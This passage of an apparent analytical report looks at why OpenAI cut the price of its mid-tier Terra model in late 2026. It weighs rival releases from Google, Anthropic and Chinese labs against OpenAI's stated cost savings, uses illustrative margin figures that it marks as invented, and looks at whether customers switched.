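But Opus led the index at the time, so it was a natural model to compare against, whatever OpenAI thought of Google. The comparison shows which competitor OpenAI wanted customers to think about, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was the reason for the price.

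TMTPost pointed out that OpenAI released Terra on the day Anthropic's prospectus, which describes the company's business and finances ahead of a share sale, became public. A cheaper OpenAI model might remind investors that Anthropic's customers had alternatives. But TMTPost did not claim that OpenAI had planned the timing, and OpenAI may not have known the prospectus date in advance. A mid-tier model also probably would not have had much effect on investors.

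#### OpenAI's own schedule

The launch was also part of a series of updates that OpenAI was publishing for 28 days in a row, and Terra was the first new model among them, according to TMTPost. OpenAI had promised something new every day, so it needed a steady supply of products, and Terra's predecessor was more than three months old. This is a good explanation for why Terra came out in late October, but it doesn't explain the $1 price.

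Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a top-tier model due in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Without Astra, OpenAI had no new rival to Opus 5.5 and could compete more easily on price than on ability. That would help explain why it emphasized a mid-tier release so heavily.

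The shelved model is a weaker explanation for the price itself. OpenAI had already halved Sol's price before the report, and its range would have had a gap below Sol with or without a new Astra.

#### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese competition is the best-documented outside pressure on OpenAI's prices, but most of the evidence comes from the summer. *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), an early August article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, treats OpenAI's July cuts as a response to Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash. It adds that heavy users had complained for months about rising token bills, so they paid close attention when similar models appeared at much lower prices.

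Kimi K3 cannot explain much of the October cut, because the old Terra, at $2/$12, was already cheaper than Kimi K3 at $3/$15. Less expensive models such as GLM-5.3-Flash are a better explanation.

#### Too many price cuts to link any two

So many companies were cutting prices that almost any release came shortly after a competitor's cut. In early August, Martindale (2026) was already describing a general race to cut prices in *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*. PYMNTS wrote that the three largest laboratories had all moved toward lower prices within weeks of each other that summer.

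OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lowered a price, started a discount or released a cheaper model on at least seven dates between 30 July and 7 October, or about once every ten days. If OpenAI had picked a launch date at random, there would have been a good chance that a competitor had cut a price in the previous few weeks. The order of two such events is therefore weak evidence that the first caused the second, and Carbon did not come before OpenAI's price cut.

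### What OpenAI says about its costs

OpenAI's explanation for its lower prices does not involve competitors. In September, it told Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, that improvements in caching and inference, the process of running a finished model, had let it charge less for better models. It gave a similar reason for the July cuts. Its announcement of Terra put more emphasis on the purpose of the price, which was to make high-volume automation practical.

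Lower costs can explain how OpenAI could cut the price, but not why it did. A company whose costs fall can keep the difference as profit. It is more likely to pass the savings on if customers can easily switch to a competitor, or if it expects them to buy much more at the lower price. OpenAI's explanation is therefore compatible with pressure from Google, Anthropic and Chinese companies.

OpenAI does not publish what the model costs to run, which would show how aggressive the price cut was. In the earlier invoice-processing example, the customer pays 2.5 cents per step with the old Terra and 1.075 cents with the new one. If the old model cost OpenAI one cent per step to run, OpenAI kept 1.5 cents. The table shows how many more steps OpenAI would have to sell with the new model to earn the same amount.

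| OpenAI's cost per step with the new Terra | Left over per step | Steps needed to match the old Terra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent (no improvement) | 0.075 cents | 20 times as many |
| 0.7 cents | 0.375 cents | 4 times as many |
| 0.4 cents | 0.675 cents | 2.2 times as many |

The cut would be an expensive attempt to win or keep customers if OpenAI's costs had not fallen. If costs had fallen by more than half, it could be an ordinary business decision that pays for itself once customers automate twice as much work. These figures are invented and the real ones could fall outside this range, but they illustrate why outsiders can't infer the motive from the size of the cut.

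OpenAI cut the price of cached input by 75%, more than any other rate. Better caching should save the most there, so the size of the cut slightly suggests a technical improvement. But competitors made similar changes at almost the same time. Artificial Analysis reported that Google gave Argon a 95% discount on cached input, up from 90% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic cut Sonnet's cached rate to match Sol's a week later. The three companies probably made similar technical improvements, and they were probably also watching each other's prices.

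Large price cuts with new models were also common before 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Anthropic Drop AI Prices and Release New Models*, Anthropic cut the input price by 67%, from $15 to $5, when it introduced Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Both Anthropic and Google had redesigned their systems to run more efficiently. Terra's cut was large, but not unusual enough to need a special explanation such as Carbon.

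### Price changes after Carbon

If OpenAI cut prices in response to Carbon, it should have done so after 28 October. The known changes are modest. By late November, OpenAI was offering 30% or 40% off Terra for non-urgent background jobs, and it had extended the promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol by just over a week. Neither applies to the difficult, urgent work for which a customer might choose Carbon, and OpenAI did not present either as a response to Google.

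OpenAI's next major release was again directed at Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 on legal tasks at one-sixth of the cost. A week earlier, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) had reported that Fable had taken first place from Carbon. OpenAI was probably comparing its model with whichever model led the market, and Google had led only briefly.

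When Carbon became generally available, Franzen wrote in the headline that it undercut Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Carbon was cheaper than Opus only during the launch discount, since the two models have the same standard price.

In the 19 November article, the two companies had swapped roles, with OpenAI offering the powerful new model and Google cutting costs with Gemini 4 Neon. PYMNTS said Neon led legal and tax benchmarks at less than half the price of competing frontier models. As with Terra, the "cut" was a new model with a lower price. Calling Neon Google's answer to Terra would not be convincing either, because Neon costs three times as much per token and suits harder work. The order of events would at least allow it, though, and the reasoning would be the same as for calling Terra an answer to Carbon.

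Google and Microsoft had both released models that make narrow decisions, such as where to send a request or whether a document complies with a rule, for a fraction of a cent per decision, according to a less prominent item in the same article. These models may matter more for Terra than Carbon does, because they compete with it much more directly for routine work. A business that uses Terra to sort invoices before processing them could give the sorting to one of these models.

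### Did customers move?

No public usage figures show customers leaving Google for Terra or choosing it over Carbon. According to Fortune, Google said on its second-quarter earnings call that API traffic to its models had grown in three months from 16 billion tokens a minute to about 22 billion. That 38% increase came well before Terra's release.

Google also said its computing capacity remained limited. If that was still true in October, Google might not have been able to serve every customer a lower price attracted, and its usage could have leveled off for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

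Useful evidence would include each model's token volumes in the weeks before and after 26 October, preferably from customers that use both companies' models. It would also have to separate new work from work that moved from another OpenAI model. Many of Terra's first customers probably came from GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, which would reduce OpenAI's revenue per task without taking business from Google.

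Even those volumes could be misleading, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. In the index tests, Argon produced 2.3 times as many output tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra. If a company moved all its work from Astra to Argon, Google would gain more than twice as many output tokens as OpenAI lost. Spending would be a better measure, but if a company switched from the old Terra to the new one and spent half as much, it would look as if it had taken business away from OpenAI.
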